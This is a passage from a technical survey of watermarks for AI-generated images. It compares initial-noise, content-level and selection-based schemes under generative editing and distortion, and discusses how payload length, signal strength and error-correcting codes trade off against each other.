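RingID's robustness comes with visible ring-shaped flaws, and the ten human raters marked it down for them. The schemes that disturb the noise least have the best FID and CLIP scores. The table has no row for unmarked images, so it ranks the schemes but doesn't show how much each one degrades the images.

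Gaussian Shading's last figure can't be compared directly with the others, because it counts only messages with all 256 bits correct, while the other schemes choose among 2,048 candidates. It still shows that high bit accuracy doesn't guarantee error-free messages. After diffusion regeneration, bit accuracy was 99.9%, but only 83% of the messages were free of errors.

Identification gets harder as the number of IDs grows, because the detector has more similar patterns to confuse:

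| Number of IDs | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent payload (bits) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Tree-Ring | 33.8% | 27.1% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| RingID | 99.5% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| HSTR | 96.0% | 93.6% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| HSQR | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

HSQR loses little over this range, but the test stops at 13 bits, well short of the 20 that a million users would need.

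### Eight schemes under five editors

*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, by the same two researchers, tests what happens when users edit such images with a new prompt. It covers the five schemes described above other than RingID, plus three more:

- ZoDiac adds a ring pattern to an existing image by inverting it, adjusting the recovered noise and generating the picture again.
- TAG-WM repeats a 256-bit message across the latent and can also locate tampering.
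- T2SMark stores a key in one latent channel and a 256-bit message in the other three.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated all the source images from 100 captions. For each caption, five editors changed an attribute, the background, an object, a pose or the style. The editors were Prompt-to-Prompt, a version of it with more accurate inversion, InfEdit, FlowEdit on Stable Diffusion 3, and FlowEdit on FLUX. They used four generative models in total, and each editor ran at four strengths.

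Lee and Cho measured detection immediately after each edit. They then applied seven distortions to the edited image, one at a time: changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, blur, denoising and two kinds of neural compression. The ranges below cover the five editors at their main settings.

| Scheme | Detected after the edit alone | Average after the edit and one distortion |
|---|---|---|
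| Tree-Ring | 63.2–80.4% | 35.6–47.1% |
| ZoDiac | 98.6–100% | 81.8–90.8% |
| PRC | 99.4–100% | 80.0–92.8% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93.4–96.5% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99.1–99.7% |
| TAG-WM | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |
| T2SMark | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |

Editing alone seriously harmed only Tree-Ring. Most of the other losses came from the distortions. PRC, for example, averaged 94% when Lee and Cho distorted unedited images, and about 92% when they distorted images after an InfEdit object swap. The brightness change was especially severe because it multiplied brightness by a random factor between 0 and 7. Reporting only the combined figure for editing and distortion would have made PRC look vulnerable to editing.

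The effect of edit strength depended on the editor. With Prompt-to-Prompt, detection hardly changed between the weakest and strongest settings. FlowEdit's strength setting on Stable Diffusion 3 controls how many of the 50 generation steps the edit covers. When the edit covered all 50, average detection across the edited images and their distorted copies fell to 17% for Tree-Ring, 65% for PRC and 74% for HSTR. HSQR remained at 97% and Gaussian Shading at nearly 100%.

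Repeated edits can weaken a watermark without lowering its detection rate. Lee and Cho applied InfEdit five times in a row, each time to the previous output. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6% and ZoDiac's from 100% to 77%, while PRC, HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark and Gaussian Shading stayed at 100%. But the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked images shrank from 20.7 to 7.8 standard deviations for HSQR and from 9.6 to 3.1 for PRC.

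These high rates are for detecting the watermark rather than reading its message. Gaussian Shading, for example, counts as detected when only 147 of its 256 bits match. Some schemes also exceeded the intended 1% false-positive rate, with PRC reaching 3.4% on new images. Correcting the thresholds lowered the combined detection rates by at most about four percentage points. Lee and Cho measured false positives only on unedited images, so the rate for edited images without a watermark is unknown.

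The results also depend on the choice of editors. All five try to preserve the original's layout, and FlowEdit on FLUX often made little progress towards the requested change at its main setting. The benchmark omits FLUX.1 Kontext, InstructPix2Pix and post-hoc watermarks such as VINE, so its figures cannot show that starting noise is a better place for a watermark than the finished picture. Lee and Cho also designed two of the eight schemes, although three rival schemes did at least as well as theirs.

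### Semantic Imprinting

*The Semantic Imprinting Hypothesis*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lee and Cho, proposes an explanation for how a watermark in the starting noise survives an editor that redraws the picture. In this account, if the marked noise follows the same bell curve as the generator's usual noise, the generator turns the watermark into stable visual features, and an editor that keeps those features also keeps the watermark. Otherwise, the watermark remains a fragile pattern that redrawing removes. The paper reports that HSQR and Gaussian Shading survived almost perfectly, while schemes with less ordinary noise degraded. This held even with InfEdit, an editor that does not retrace the original generation process.

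The mechanism is plausible because the starting noise influences where things appear in the picture, and these editors are meant to keep them there. But the later benchmark only partly fits the hypothesis. ZoDiac uses the same kind of ring pattern as Tree-Ring, yet it survived nearly every single edit. PRC's noise should be indistinguishable from ordinary noise, but after edits and distortions it did worse than HSTR, whose noise contains rings.

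A simpler measure, the gap between the detector's scores for marked and unmarked images before any edit, explains the results better. Tree-Ring had the smallest gap, at 4 standard deviations, followed by ZoDiac and PRC at 8 to 10, HSTR at 11, and HSQR and T2SMark above 20. Combined survival after edits and distortions followed nearly the same order. When Lee and Cho strengthened the patterns in Tree-Ring and HSTR, the gap after editing widened with all three editors they tried, even though a stronger pattern replaces more of the ordinary noise. They also tested whether watermarks survive because edits miss the parts of the image that the detector relies on, but adding the overlap between the edits and those parts to their statistical model barely improved its predictions.

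The word "semantic" also suggests that changing what the picture shows should damage the watermark more than changing its surface. *Understanding Semantic Perturbations on In-Processing Generative Image Watermarks* (Nakra and Wu, 2026) provides a way to check this. Nakra and Wu used an inpainting model to give the largest object in each generated image a new texture, replace it with another object of the same kind, or replace it with something entirely different, such as swapping a dog for a fire hydrant. In a fourth test, they changed the style of the whole image. To measure the change in meaning, they had a vision-language model caption each image before and after the edit, then scored how similar the captions were, with 1 meaning no change.

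The table gives detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The caption similarities are for the Tree-Ring images, and those for the other schemes are close. Stable Signature, included for comparison, fine-tunes the generator's decoder network and does not use the starting noise.

| Edit | Caption similarity | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texture on the object | 0.78 | 97% | 100% | 10% |
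| Different object of the same kind | 0.77 | 98% | 100% | 1% |
| Object of another kind | 0.65 | 98% | 100% | 3% |
| New style for the whole image | 0.56 | 67% | 99% | 44% |

The warning in Nakra and Wu's abstract that semantic edits can reduce detectability to near zero applies to Stable Signature, not to the two initial-noise watermarks. Tree-Ring survived as often when a dog was replaced with a fire hydrant as when the dog was given a new texture. Its signal weakened as the edited area grew, and weakened most under the style change, which altered every pixel. The style change also altered the captions most, so that test alone cannot show whether the edit's area or its change in meaning weakened the signal.

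Seam carving narrows a picture by removing the least noticeable paths of pixels, which leaves the scene recognisable but shifts its parts sideways. Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy fell to 83% after Nakra and Wu removed 10% of the seams, and to 68% after they removed 50%. None of the edits in the table lowered it below 98%. The watermark therefore seems to depend much more on where parts of the picture are than on what they depict. Nakra and Wu also doubt that these watermarks have any stable connection to the scene's meaning. Semantic Imprinting remains possible if "visual features" means local structure in fixed positions, but calling these watermarks semantic is misleading.

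The results also suggest that much of the payload survives. Gaussian Shading kept 98.9–99.7% of its bits after the four edits, and 98.4% when the inpainting model came from a different family than the generator. A service would still need error correction to read whole messages.

### Steering the first steps of generation

In January 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, extended the watermark from the starting noise into the generation process. Their scheme, PAI, computes the noise from a user's secret key $K$ and a random value $S$ derived from the time of generation:

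$$z_T = \sqrt{-2\ln S}\;\cos\!\big(2\pi\,\Phi(K)\big)$$

This is a standard formula for producing bell-curve noise. During the first five of 50 steps, PAI also multiplies the estimated clean latent by $1 + 0.1K$, which shifts the picture slightly in a direction that depends on the key. To check an image, the service inverts it with the claimed key, undoing those shifts, and compares the result with the noise that the key and timestamp should have produced. A large average difference means the key is wrong or the image has no watermark.

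The recovered noise differs from the expected noise where someone has changed the picture, so a map of the differences also shows roughly which region changed. Liu and colleagues compared this method with EditGuard, a post-hoc watermark made for the same purpose, using the F1 score. This score measures how well the marked region matches the altered one, and 100% is a perfect match.

| Alteration | EditGuard, F1 | PAI, F1 | EditGuard, owner verified | PAI, owner verified |
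|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoshop edits | 86.1% | 66.2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Face swap | 85.5% | 84.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Full-image inpainting | 34.0% | 80.0% | 0.1% | 100% |

EditGuard is a better choice than PAI for locating conventional local edits. But rewriting the whole image with a generative model destroys EditGuard's watermark and the location information in it, while PAI's map remains useful.

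It is less clear that steering the first steps makes a watermark last longer. In Liu and colleagues' tests of deliberate removal, Gaussian Shading, which uses only the starting noise, verified the owner in 99.9% of cases, compared with 99.0% for PAI, which also steers the first steps. PAI was better at rejecting forged watermarks. Their image quality was similar (FID 29.3 for PAI and 29.5 for Gaussian Shading). Tree-Ring did better than both at 28.4, the reverse of its position in Lee and Cho's comparison, although both teams used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and captions from the same collection. FID differences of one or two points are therefore a weak basis for choosing between these schemes.

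PAI also gives up payload and variety. It confirms a key that someone presents but does not read out a message, and the check needs a timestamp stored in the image's metadata, which platforms often strip. Liu and colleagues found that verification still worked after they altered the timestamps. The formula suggests this is because $S$ affects only the size of each number, while the key alone determines its sign. But all of a user's images therefore start from the same pattern of signs, as they do when Gaussian Shading reuses a key.

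### Where these schemes can be used

An initial-noise watermark must be added before the image is generated, so it cannot protect a photograph or an existing generated image. ZoDiac avoids this limit by regenerating the image, but Lee and Cho measured a processing time of more than seven minutes per image, and the result only approximates the original. BiSLW, which writes into the latent representation after denoising, can mark existing images more easily.

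Marking a new image takes almost no extra time, and most of the extra computation happens at detection. All eight schemes in the October benchmark rely on inversion, which typically takes 50 passes through a large network, while a post-hoc decoder takes one. The detector also needs a model close enough to the original generator to recover the starting noise, but it does not need the editor's model. Lee and Cho inverted images edited with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX using Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had generated the originals. A company that replaces its generator every few months would have to keep the old versions running to check old images, and might have to try several of them on an image of unknown origin. Outsiders could check images themselves only if the company released a suitable model.

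Nearly all the evidence on these schemes comes from 512×512 images made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022. Newer generators use different latent spaces and different samplers, and some of these samplers take only a few steps or add fresh noise along the way. Inversion may recover the starting noise less accurately from their images, so a designer would need to measure its accuracy before relying on the survival rates above.

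## Carrying the message in what the image shows

A content-level watermark writes its message into the scene, for example by drawing a boat red for 1 and blue for 0. An editor that keeps the boat's colour also keeps the bit. The payload ceiling for faint signals doesn't apply to this kind of watermark. In *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing*, Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest tying the watermark to the main content so that a diffusion editor has to reproduce it. An edit that changes the attribute carrying the message, such as painting the boat green, still destroys the bit.

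Researchers call these watermarks "semantic", but they also use the word for initial-noise watermarks, which seem to depend more on where things are in a picture than on what those things are. They use it as well for payloads that describe the original scene, as in *OF-SemWat* by Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2025) and *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (2026).

### How many bits a scene can hold

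A scene with $k$ yes-or-no attributes has $2^k$ combinations, so the attributes carry at most $k$ bits. A red or blue boat, a lit or unlit lamp, and a dog or no dog make eight combinations, or three bits. A 20-bit user ID would need 20 such attributes, and a decoder would have to recognise all of them reliably.

Correlated attributes carry less. Suppose one bit is an open umbrella and another is a wet street. To keep its pictures plausible, a generator lets the two disagree in only 10% of them. If each attribute appears half the time, the pair carries

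$$1 + h(0.1) = 1.47 \text{ bits}$$

instead of 2, where $h$ is the coin-flip uncertainty used earlier for bit accuracy.

Edits reduce the payload further. The edit "make it evening" will probably light the lamp, whichever bit it encoded. If the lamp is known to be unreliable, the decoder can ignore it and read the other two bits. If it isn't known which attribute changed, the message needs error correction. A standard Hamming code stores four bits in seven attributes and can correct an error in any one of them. But a change of lighting may alter the lamp, the sky and the windows together, which is more than that code can correct.

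### Adding a visible concept

*FeatMark* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses visible concepts to trace imitations. It is for people whose published photographs or artworks someone might use to fine-tune an image generator to copy their face or style. The aim is for the copies to carry a mark the owner can recognise.

FeatMark starts from a bank of small visual concepts, such as a beard. Each entry has phrases for recognising the concept, a description of where it belongs and an instruction for an editing model. FeatMark uses the CLIP network to score how well each concept matches the owner's pictures. It keeps concepts whose scores are high and steady across the pictures, and drops near-duplicates. An editing model then adds the chosen concept inside a masked region.

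The owner keeps these edited pictures private. For publication, FeatMark adds a faint pattern to each original. The pattern is optimised so that an image encoder represents the marked original almost as it does the edited version. A generator fine-tuned on the published pictures then learns the concept and draws it visibly in its own images.

Li and colleagues use 48-bit messages and describe the bits as the presence or strength of concepts. They train the decoder to output the owner's message for marked images and that message with every bit flipped for unmarked ones. On one set of faces, unmarked images therefore match about 3% of the message's bits, where independent bits would match 50%. Because the 48 bits are trained to flip together, the owner can learn little from them beyond whether the mark is present, and each owner needs a separate decoder.

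The table shows bit accuracy on the imitations. VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ are collections of faces, and WikiArt contains paintings.

| Collection | Marked, unaltered | Marked, after JPEG | Marked, after a crop | Unmarked, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 98% | 99% | 75% | 3% |
| CelebA-HQ | 92% | 94% | 31% | 16% |
| WikiArt | 99% | 99% | 26% | 1% |

The method is least robust to cropping, which Li and colleagues explain can cut out the region containing the concept. But their crop keeps 90% of the image and would rarely remove a concept such as a beard, so the decoder may also be sensitive to framing.

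On VGGFace2, standard diffusion regeneration of the imitations lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Stronger regeneration, which Li and colleagues designed as a harder test of FeatMark, lowered it by 20–32 points in every test except cropping. Adding noise to the published pictures and restoring them with an upscaling model before fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 19–31 points, again except after cropping. The mark still carried over with 96–98% accuracy when the imitator used an older version of Stable Diffusion. It became unreliable when the imitator also had enough clean pictures. With four published pictures and eight clean ones, the gap between marked and unmarked images shrank from 95 points to 20.

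When Li and colleagues tried to edit the concept back out of the imitations, accuracy fell by at most nine points, which casts doubt on whether the decoder reads that concept. The edits may have targeted the wrong concept, or the decoder may respond to other traces of the training pictures.

Li and colleagues measured fidelity as the quality of the imitations, compared with those from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. FID worsened from 172 to 181 on VGGFace2, from 129 to 142 on CelebA-HQ and from 306 to 322 on WikiArt. On VGGFace2, precision, which measures how realistic the images are, fell from 0.65 to 0.47, and recall, which measures how much of the originals' variety they cover, fell from 0.28 to 0.19. In a study, 49 participants compared marked and unmarked imitations. They picked the marked one as more realistic 48–49% of the time, and as the better match to the edit instruction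 78–83% of the time. The concept is therefore easy to overlook, but most viewers can see it when they know what to look for.

A weaker pattern in the published pictures improves fidelity but weakens the mark. On VGGFace2, halving the pattern's permitted strength lowered accuracy from 98% to 85%, and reducing it to a tenth of the original lowered accuracy to 25%.

These experiments show that a generator can learn a visible concept and reproduce it in new images. They don't test the most important case for editing, in which a user changes the published picture itself. That picture contains only the faint pattern, so an editor has no visible concept to preserve.

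### Choosing a picture instead of changing one

A service that generates images can watermark them without altering any of them. A prompt such as "two women with umbrellas" leaves the layout, colours and poses open, so a generator returns a different scene each time. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, generate several candidates and use a secret key to choose which one the user gets. The method is "black-box" because the service needs only the generator's finished images, not its starting noise or internal workings.

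1. The service generates $N$ images from the prompt, for example 32.

2. An encoder network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Images with similar content should have vectors pointing in similar directions.

3. A set of $M$ random flat boundaries, all passing through the origin, divides the space of vectors. Each boundary gives one bit, depending on which side the vector falls. The $M$ bits form the image's code.

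4. The key $\kappa$ gives every code $c$ a fixed score $F_\kappa(c)$ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If $n_c$ candidates share code $c$, the service picks the code with the largest value of

   $$F_\kappa(c)^{1/n_c}$$

   and returns one of its images at random.

Suppose two of four candidate images share code A, which scores 0.64, while the other two have codes B and C, which score 0.7 and 0.3. Because two images share A, we take the square root of its score, which is 0.8. A now has the highest score, so the user gets one of its two images. Without the root, each code would be chosen equally often over many keys, and images that share a code would appear too rarely.

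With the root, each candidate has a $1/N$ chance of selection when averaged over all possible keys. The user's image therefore has the same probability distribution as an ordinary output from the generator, which is what "distortion-free" means here. The guarantee doesn't hold for each key separately, so a service that keeps one key will favour some kinds of picture over others.

To check an image, the detector computes its code and looks up the score. It doesn't need the generator or inversion. An unmarked image is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. A marked image has the highest of up to 32 scores, which averages 0.97 if all 32 codes differ. In the experiments, the detector also tries flipping each bit whose boundary lies close to the image's vector, one at a time, and keeps the highest score.

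The encoder has to produce similar vectors for altered copies of an image and different vectors for separate images from the same prompt. If all 32 candidates had the same code, choosing among them would carry no signal. Yossef and colleagues call the variation that the encoder can detect "semantic entropy". To increase it, they fine-tuned DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on pairs of altered copies and pairs of separate images from the same prompt. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 images from the same prompt, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.63 to 0.22.

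### The limits of selection

The service can return an image that passes the detector only if at least one candidate passes. Each candidate passes by chance at the false-positive rate, so with $N$ candidates the detection rate for single images is at most $N$ times that rate. With 32 candidates and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector can flag at most 32% of marked images under any selection scheme. Detecting 95% would take at least 95 candidates.

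The number of candidate images also limits the payload, because a choice among $N$ images conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or five bits for 32 candidates. At that rate, a 20-bit user number would need at least four images, even with perfect decoding. The scheme as tested is zero-bit, meaning it only checks for a particular key.

Yossef and colleagues therefore average the scores of several images from one source, such as a social media profile. They compared their scheme with Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and SEAL, which all mark the starting noise. *SEAL* (Arabi, Witter and colleagues, 2025) also ties the noise to the picture's content. It first generates a trial image from the prompt, captions it and turns the caption into a vector. Hashes of that vector determine 1,024 patches of starting noise for the final image. The detector captions the image it receives, computes the noise patches from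 that caption, and counts how many match the noise recovered by inversion.

The next table covers unedited images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. FID here compares marked images with unmarked ones from the same prompts, and the FID between two unmarked sets is 4.64. The third column shows the change in variety among images from one prompt. Detection is at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Scheme | FID | Change in variety | Detected, one image | Detected, five images | Detected, ten images |
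|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, 8 candidates, 4-bit code | 4.75 | −0.5% | 4.9% | 52.3% | 69.7% |
| Selection, 16 candidates, 8-bit code | 5.04 | −1.2% | 8.6% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Selection, 32 candidates, 12-bit code | 5.22 | −1.0% | 13.5% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Tree-Ring | 5.61 | +0.4% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian Shading | 5.42 | −9.1% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| SEAL | 6.88 | −13.2% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

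Selection changed the distribution of images the least, even with a fixed key. Gaussian Shading reduced variety, which is consistent with the concern about reusing one pattern of signs. However, all three noise-based schemes are far better than selection for judging a single image.

The batch results also depend on the images being unrelated. Yossef and colleagues built each batch from different prompts. If an account posts only pictures of one cat, many of them may have the same code, and so the same score. If that score happens to be high, averaging over the batch will not correct the false alarm.

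### Detection after editing

Yossef and colleagues tested 20 ordinary edit settings. Fourteen compressed the image with JPEG or changed its appearance through blur, noise, filtering, brightness or contrast, and the other six cropped or shifted it. They also made 80 edits with Qwen-Image-Edit, an instruction-following editor, which recoloured a minor object, removed background clutter, added a small cat or moved the camera. They checked that each edit kept the main subject and scene.

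This table gives the detection rate for single images, with the threshold set for 20% false positives on unedited images. A rate near 20% therefore means that almost none of the watermark is left.

| Scheme | Appearance and compression | Crops and shifts | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, 8 candidates | 55.4% | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Selection, 16 candidates | 76.6% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Selection, 32 candidates | 83.5% | 48.2% | 66.2% |
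| Tree-Ring | 100% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| SEAL | 97.9% | 14.5% | 10.0% |

After generative edits, selection outperforms Tree-Ring at the lenient threshold but not at 1% false positives, where Tree-Ring detected 17.5% of the edited images and the 32-candidate scheme detected 7.5%. Testing images in batches helps after ordinary edits. With batches of ten images and 1% false positives, the 32-candidate scheme detected 93% of batches after changes of appearance and 34% after crops and shifts.

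Gaussian Shading's 37.5% is surprising because Lee and Cho detected the watermark in every image edited with five other editors, even at a stricter threshold. Small shifts in the picture could explain the difference. In Yossef and colleagues' tests, shifting the image by eight pixels, about one position in the latent grid, reduced Gaussian Shading's detection rate to 23.5%. If Qwen-Image-Edit moves the scene slightly as it redraws, the signs no longer line up. Whatever the cause, the high survival rates for initial-noise watermarks may not carry over to newer editors.

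SEAL's low score is partly intentional. Arabi and colleagues want the watermark to fail when someone adds an offensive object to a marked image, so that the service isn't blamed for it. They calculate that detection falls from 99.8% to 5% as the angle between the old and new caption vectors grows from 50° to 60°. Pasting in a cat, a house or a person rotated the vector by 60–71° on average. Regenerating an image without a new instruction leaves the caption much the same, and SEAL kept 98% detection accuracy in that case.

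Longer codes make selection easier to detect before editing but more fragile afterwards. If an edit leaves the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors at $\rho$, the chance that all $M$ bits stay the same is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}\right)^{M}$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, a 4-bit code survives 65% of the time and a 12-bit code 28%. Also checking for nearby codes recovers some of the losses. After Qwen-Image-Edit, the 16-candidate scheme with its 8-bit code kept 85% of its initial detections, compared with 75% for the 32-candidate scheme.

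### Deciding what counts as content

The encoder determines which edits the watermark survives. Yossef and colleagues replaced their encoder with two specialised ones, one that represents style and one that represents depth and layout. When InstructPix2Pix turned images into oil paintings, watercolours and pencil sketches, the layout encoder kept 86–94% of its initial detections and the style encoder kept 25–37%. After shifting, cropping and mirroring, the layout encoder kept 24–26% and the style encoder 56–90%. A designer can therefore match the encoder to the edits that users are likely to make, but neither of these encoders withstands both kinds of edit well.

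When an edit replaces the content, the watermark disappears. In a separate test, Qwen-Image-Edit changed the main subject, the setting or the action in images from 180 prompts. The 32-candidate scheme then hardly distinguished marked images from unmarked ones, flagging 22–23% of the former and 17–22% of the latter. Tree-Ring still separated them to some extent, flagging 50% of marked images and 32% of unmarked ones after a change of subject. A watermark in the content is therefore a poor choice for tracing an image through a complete change of scene.

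### When the picture has to stay as it is

Pixel measures such as PSNR can miss a change in an image's meaning. Suppose an encoder adds a 40×40-pixel object to a 512×512 image and changes each pixel value in that area by 50. The PSNR is 36.3 decibels, only one decibel below VINE-Robust's, yet on a medical scan the new spot could look like a lesion. A designer who adds content needs people to check what the image now shows.

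Unmarked images can also contain the message by chance. With ten independent attributes, each present in half of all pictures, one unmarked image in 1,024 matches completely. If the decoder tolerates one wrong attribute to allow for edits, about 1.1% match. If each attribute is instead present in 80% of pictures, 11% match completely. Rarer attributes produce fewer chance matches but are more likely to look out of place.

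Yossef and colleagues address this problem with secret scoring. No particular object counts as a mark, and the threshold sets how many unmarked images pass as marked. In their main robustness tests, the false-positive rate on edited unmarked images stayed between 17% and 21%, close to the intended 20%.

Selection also avoids adding anything to the scene, but it requires generating up to 32 images for each one released. Yossef and colleagues suggest predicting an image's code partway through generation and abandoning weak candidates early, but haven't built this. Their scheme already works with a closed commercial generator, OpenAI's GPT Image. With eight candidates per prompt, it detected 65% of single images and 98% of five-image batches at a 20% false positive rate.

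A news photographer or a radiologist can't use this method, because the picture has to record one particular scene. A camera can take a burst of frames, but their encodings would be nearly identical, leaving little to choose between. FeatMark works around this by keeping the altered version private and publishing the original with a faint pattern, but that gives up the advantage of a visible message if someone edits the published picture. For photographs and scans, designers can only use post-hoc watermarks and signed metadata.

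## Choosing payload length, strength and detection threshold

After deciding where the watermark goes, a designer has to choose the length of the message, the strength of the signal and the score at which the detector reports a match. Length and strength trade off against each other because the total change to the image must stay invisible. The threshold then determines how much the image can be damaged before detection fails.

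### Repeating each bit

The simplest protection against errors is to write each message bit several times and have the decoder take a majority vote. If each copy survives an edit with probability 0.7 and the errors are independent, a majority of five copies is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.7^i\, 0.3^{5-i} = 0.837$$

With five copies of each bit, a 100-bit watermark carries 20 message bits. The decoder recovers each message bit with 83.7% accuracy, so it gets all 20 right in only about 3% of images. Recovering the full message from 90% of images would take 37 copies of each bit, or a 740-bit watermark.

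Counting votes also wastes information. Most decoders output a number for each bit, and a number near zero means the bit is doubtful. Adding up the five numbers instead of counting votes would reach 88%, assuming bell-curve noise.

### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes protect a message's bits together by turning the message into a codeword, a longer string of bits that the encoder embeds. *UniMark* (2026), a watermark for image generators that build a picture piece by piece, uses BCH codes, a standard family. One of them turns a 64-bit message into a 127-bit codeword and can correct up to ten wrong bits, wherever they occur.

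With a fixed total energy, spreading the watermark over 127 bits instead of 64 gives each bit about half as much energy. This table compares the two options, again assuming independent bell-curve noise.

| Accuracy of the 127 code bits | Messages read with the BCH code | Messages read with the same energy on 64 uncoded bits |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 52% |
| 90% | 27% | 10% |
| 85% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

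The code helps a great deal when the signal is fairly good and hardly at all when it is poor.

Designers can also combine the two methods. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) describes a scheme whose 32-bit version repeats each code bit five times and uses a BCH code to correct the remaining errors. In the 64-bit example, five copies would raise bit accuracy from 80% to 94%, and the BCH code would then recover 88% of the messages, but the 64 message bits would occupy 635 positions.

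### Why codes fail near 50%

If a decoder gets a share $p$ of the code bits right and the errors are independent, $n$ code bits can carry at most $n\,(1 - h(p))$ message bits, where $h$ is the coin-flip uncertainty from the earlier calculations. For 100 code bits, the limits are:

| Bit accuracy | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most message bits any code can deliver | 71 | 53 | 28 | 12 | 3 | 0.7 | 0 |

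When bit accuracy is near 50%, the limit is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from 50%. Halving the decoder's advantage over guessing therefore quadruples the redundancy needed. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that error correction can recover a message after a mild edit but not after one that pushes bit accuracy towards chance.

Only very long codes approach these limits. At 80% accuracy, a standard estimate for short codes gives about 21 message bits if the decoder is allowed to fail on one image in ten, and about 12 if it is allowed to fail on one in a hundred.

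A watermark with many positions can use much more redundancy. *Reject and Report* (2026), a scheme for generated images, spreads 152 bits over 16,384 latent coordinates, so the message is less than 1% of the codeword's length. An ideal code at that rate would need only about 56% of the code bits to be correct. Twenty-four of the 152 bits are a checksum, which lets the decoder detect a misread message. A random wrong message passes this check about once in 17 million tries.

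Gesny and Giboulot measured how much information each code bit can still carry after a distortion. TrustMark's 100 code bits could deliver about 95 message bits after JPEG compression at quality 50, but none after their crop or a 90-degree rotation. No error-correcting code can recover the message in those two cases, so the designer has to change the watermark itself. PixelSeal could still deliver about three-quarters of its 256 bits after either the same crop or rotation. TrustMark survived cropping in Tang and Bharati's tests, so the result probably depends on how much of the image is removed.

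### Errors that occur together

Repeating a bit helps only if its copies can fail separately. If an edit always destroys all five copies or none of them, voting among them is no more accurate than reading a single copy.

Errors can also cluster in particular images. Suppose an editor leaves the messages in half of the images intact and erases them from the other half, so that the decoder can only guess each bit. The average bit accuracy is 75%, but an error-correcting code would not help, because the first half has no errors to correct and the second half has no message left to recover.

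Errors clustered in this way even under JPEG compression. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 25 configurations of image watermarks on 85 pictures. At a low strength, PixelSeal's average bit accuracy was 98.8%. If errors were independent, all 256 bits would be correct in about 5% of images, but they were correct in 32%. The errors were concentrated in the remaining images, so a designer who chooses a code based on the average accuracy would give those images too little protection.

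Scattering the copies of each bit across the whole picture can reduce the problem. If a masked edit then redraws the left half, each bit loses about half its copies, whereas some bits would disappear entirely if their copies were grouped together. Giving the decoder the location of the redrawn region also helps, because the BCH code that corrects ten errors at unknown positions can fill in 20 missing bits if their positions are known.

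### Setting the strength

Many encoders have a setting that multiplies the watermark's pixel changes. Kazempourradi and colleagues varied this setting for PixelSeal and measured the results after JPEG compression at quality 75. A known message counts as confirmed when at least 167 of the 256 bits match.

| Strength | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy | Known message confirmed | All 256 bits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
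| 0.1 | 51.6 | 90.7% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.125 | 49.8 | 96.5% | 98.8% | 10.6% |
| 0.15 | 48.3 | 98.8% | 100% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 (default) | 45.9 | 99.8% | 100% | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 | 99.9% | 100% | 87.1% |

A service that only confirms known messages could use a strength of 0.15. A service that has to read unknown messages needs more strength or an error-correcting code, and the code looks like the better choice. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly quadruples the watermark's energy, yet 13% of messages still contain an error. TrustMark, which has a built-in error-correcting code, recovered every message without error at 42.1 decibels, although its messages are only 61 bits long.

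Increasing the strength can even make a watermark harder to read. In the same team's video tests, Video Seal recovered fewer bits at a strength of 1.1 than at 0.4. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that compression damages such a strong signal and that the decoder had not been trained on one. A designer would have to repeat these measurements with the generative edits expected in use, because JPEG results do not predict how well a watermark survives those edits.

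### What a longer payload costs

Pandit tested BiSLW, which embeds a watermark in two latent frequency bands, with several payload lengths. Increasing the payload from 32 to 128 bits lowered the PSNR from 38.8 to 36.3 decibels, which means about 77% more squared error in the image. Bit accuracy after the combined ordinary distortions fell from 98% to 87%.

At 87% bit accuracy, the decoder would almost never get all 128 bits right. But if the errors are independent, an ideal error-correcting code could still recover about 57 message bits from the longer watermark, compared with 27 from the shorter one. Embedding more bits at lower accuracy can therefore be worthwhile, provided the designer uses the extra bits for redundancy.

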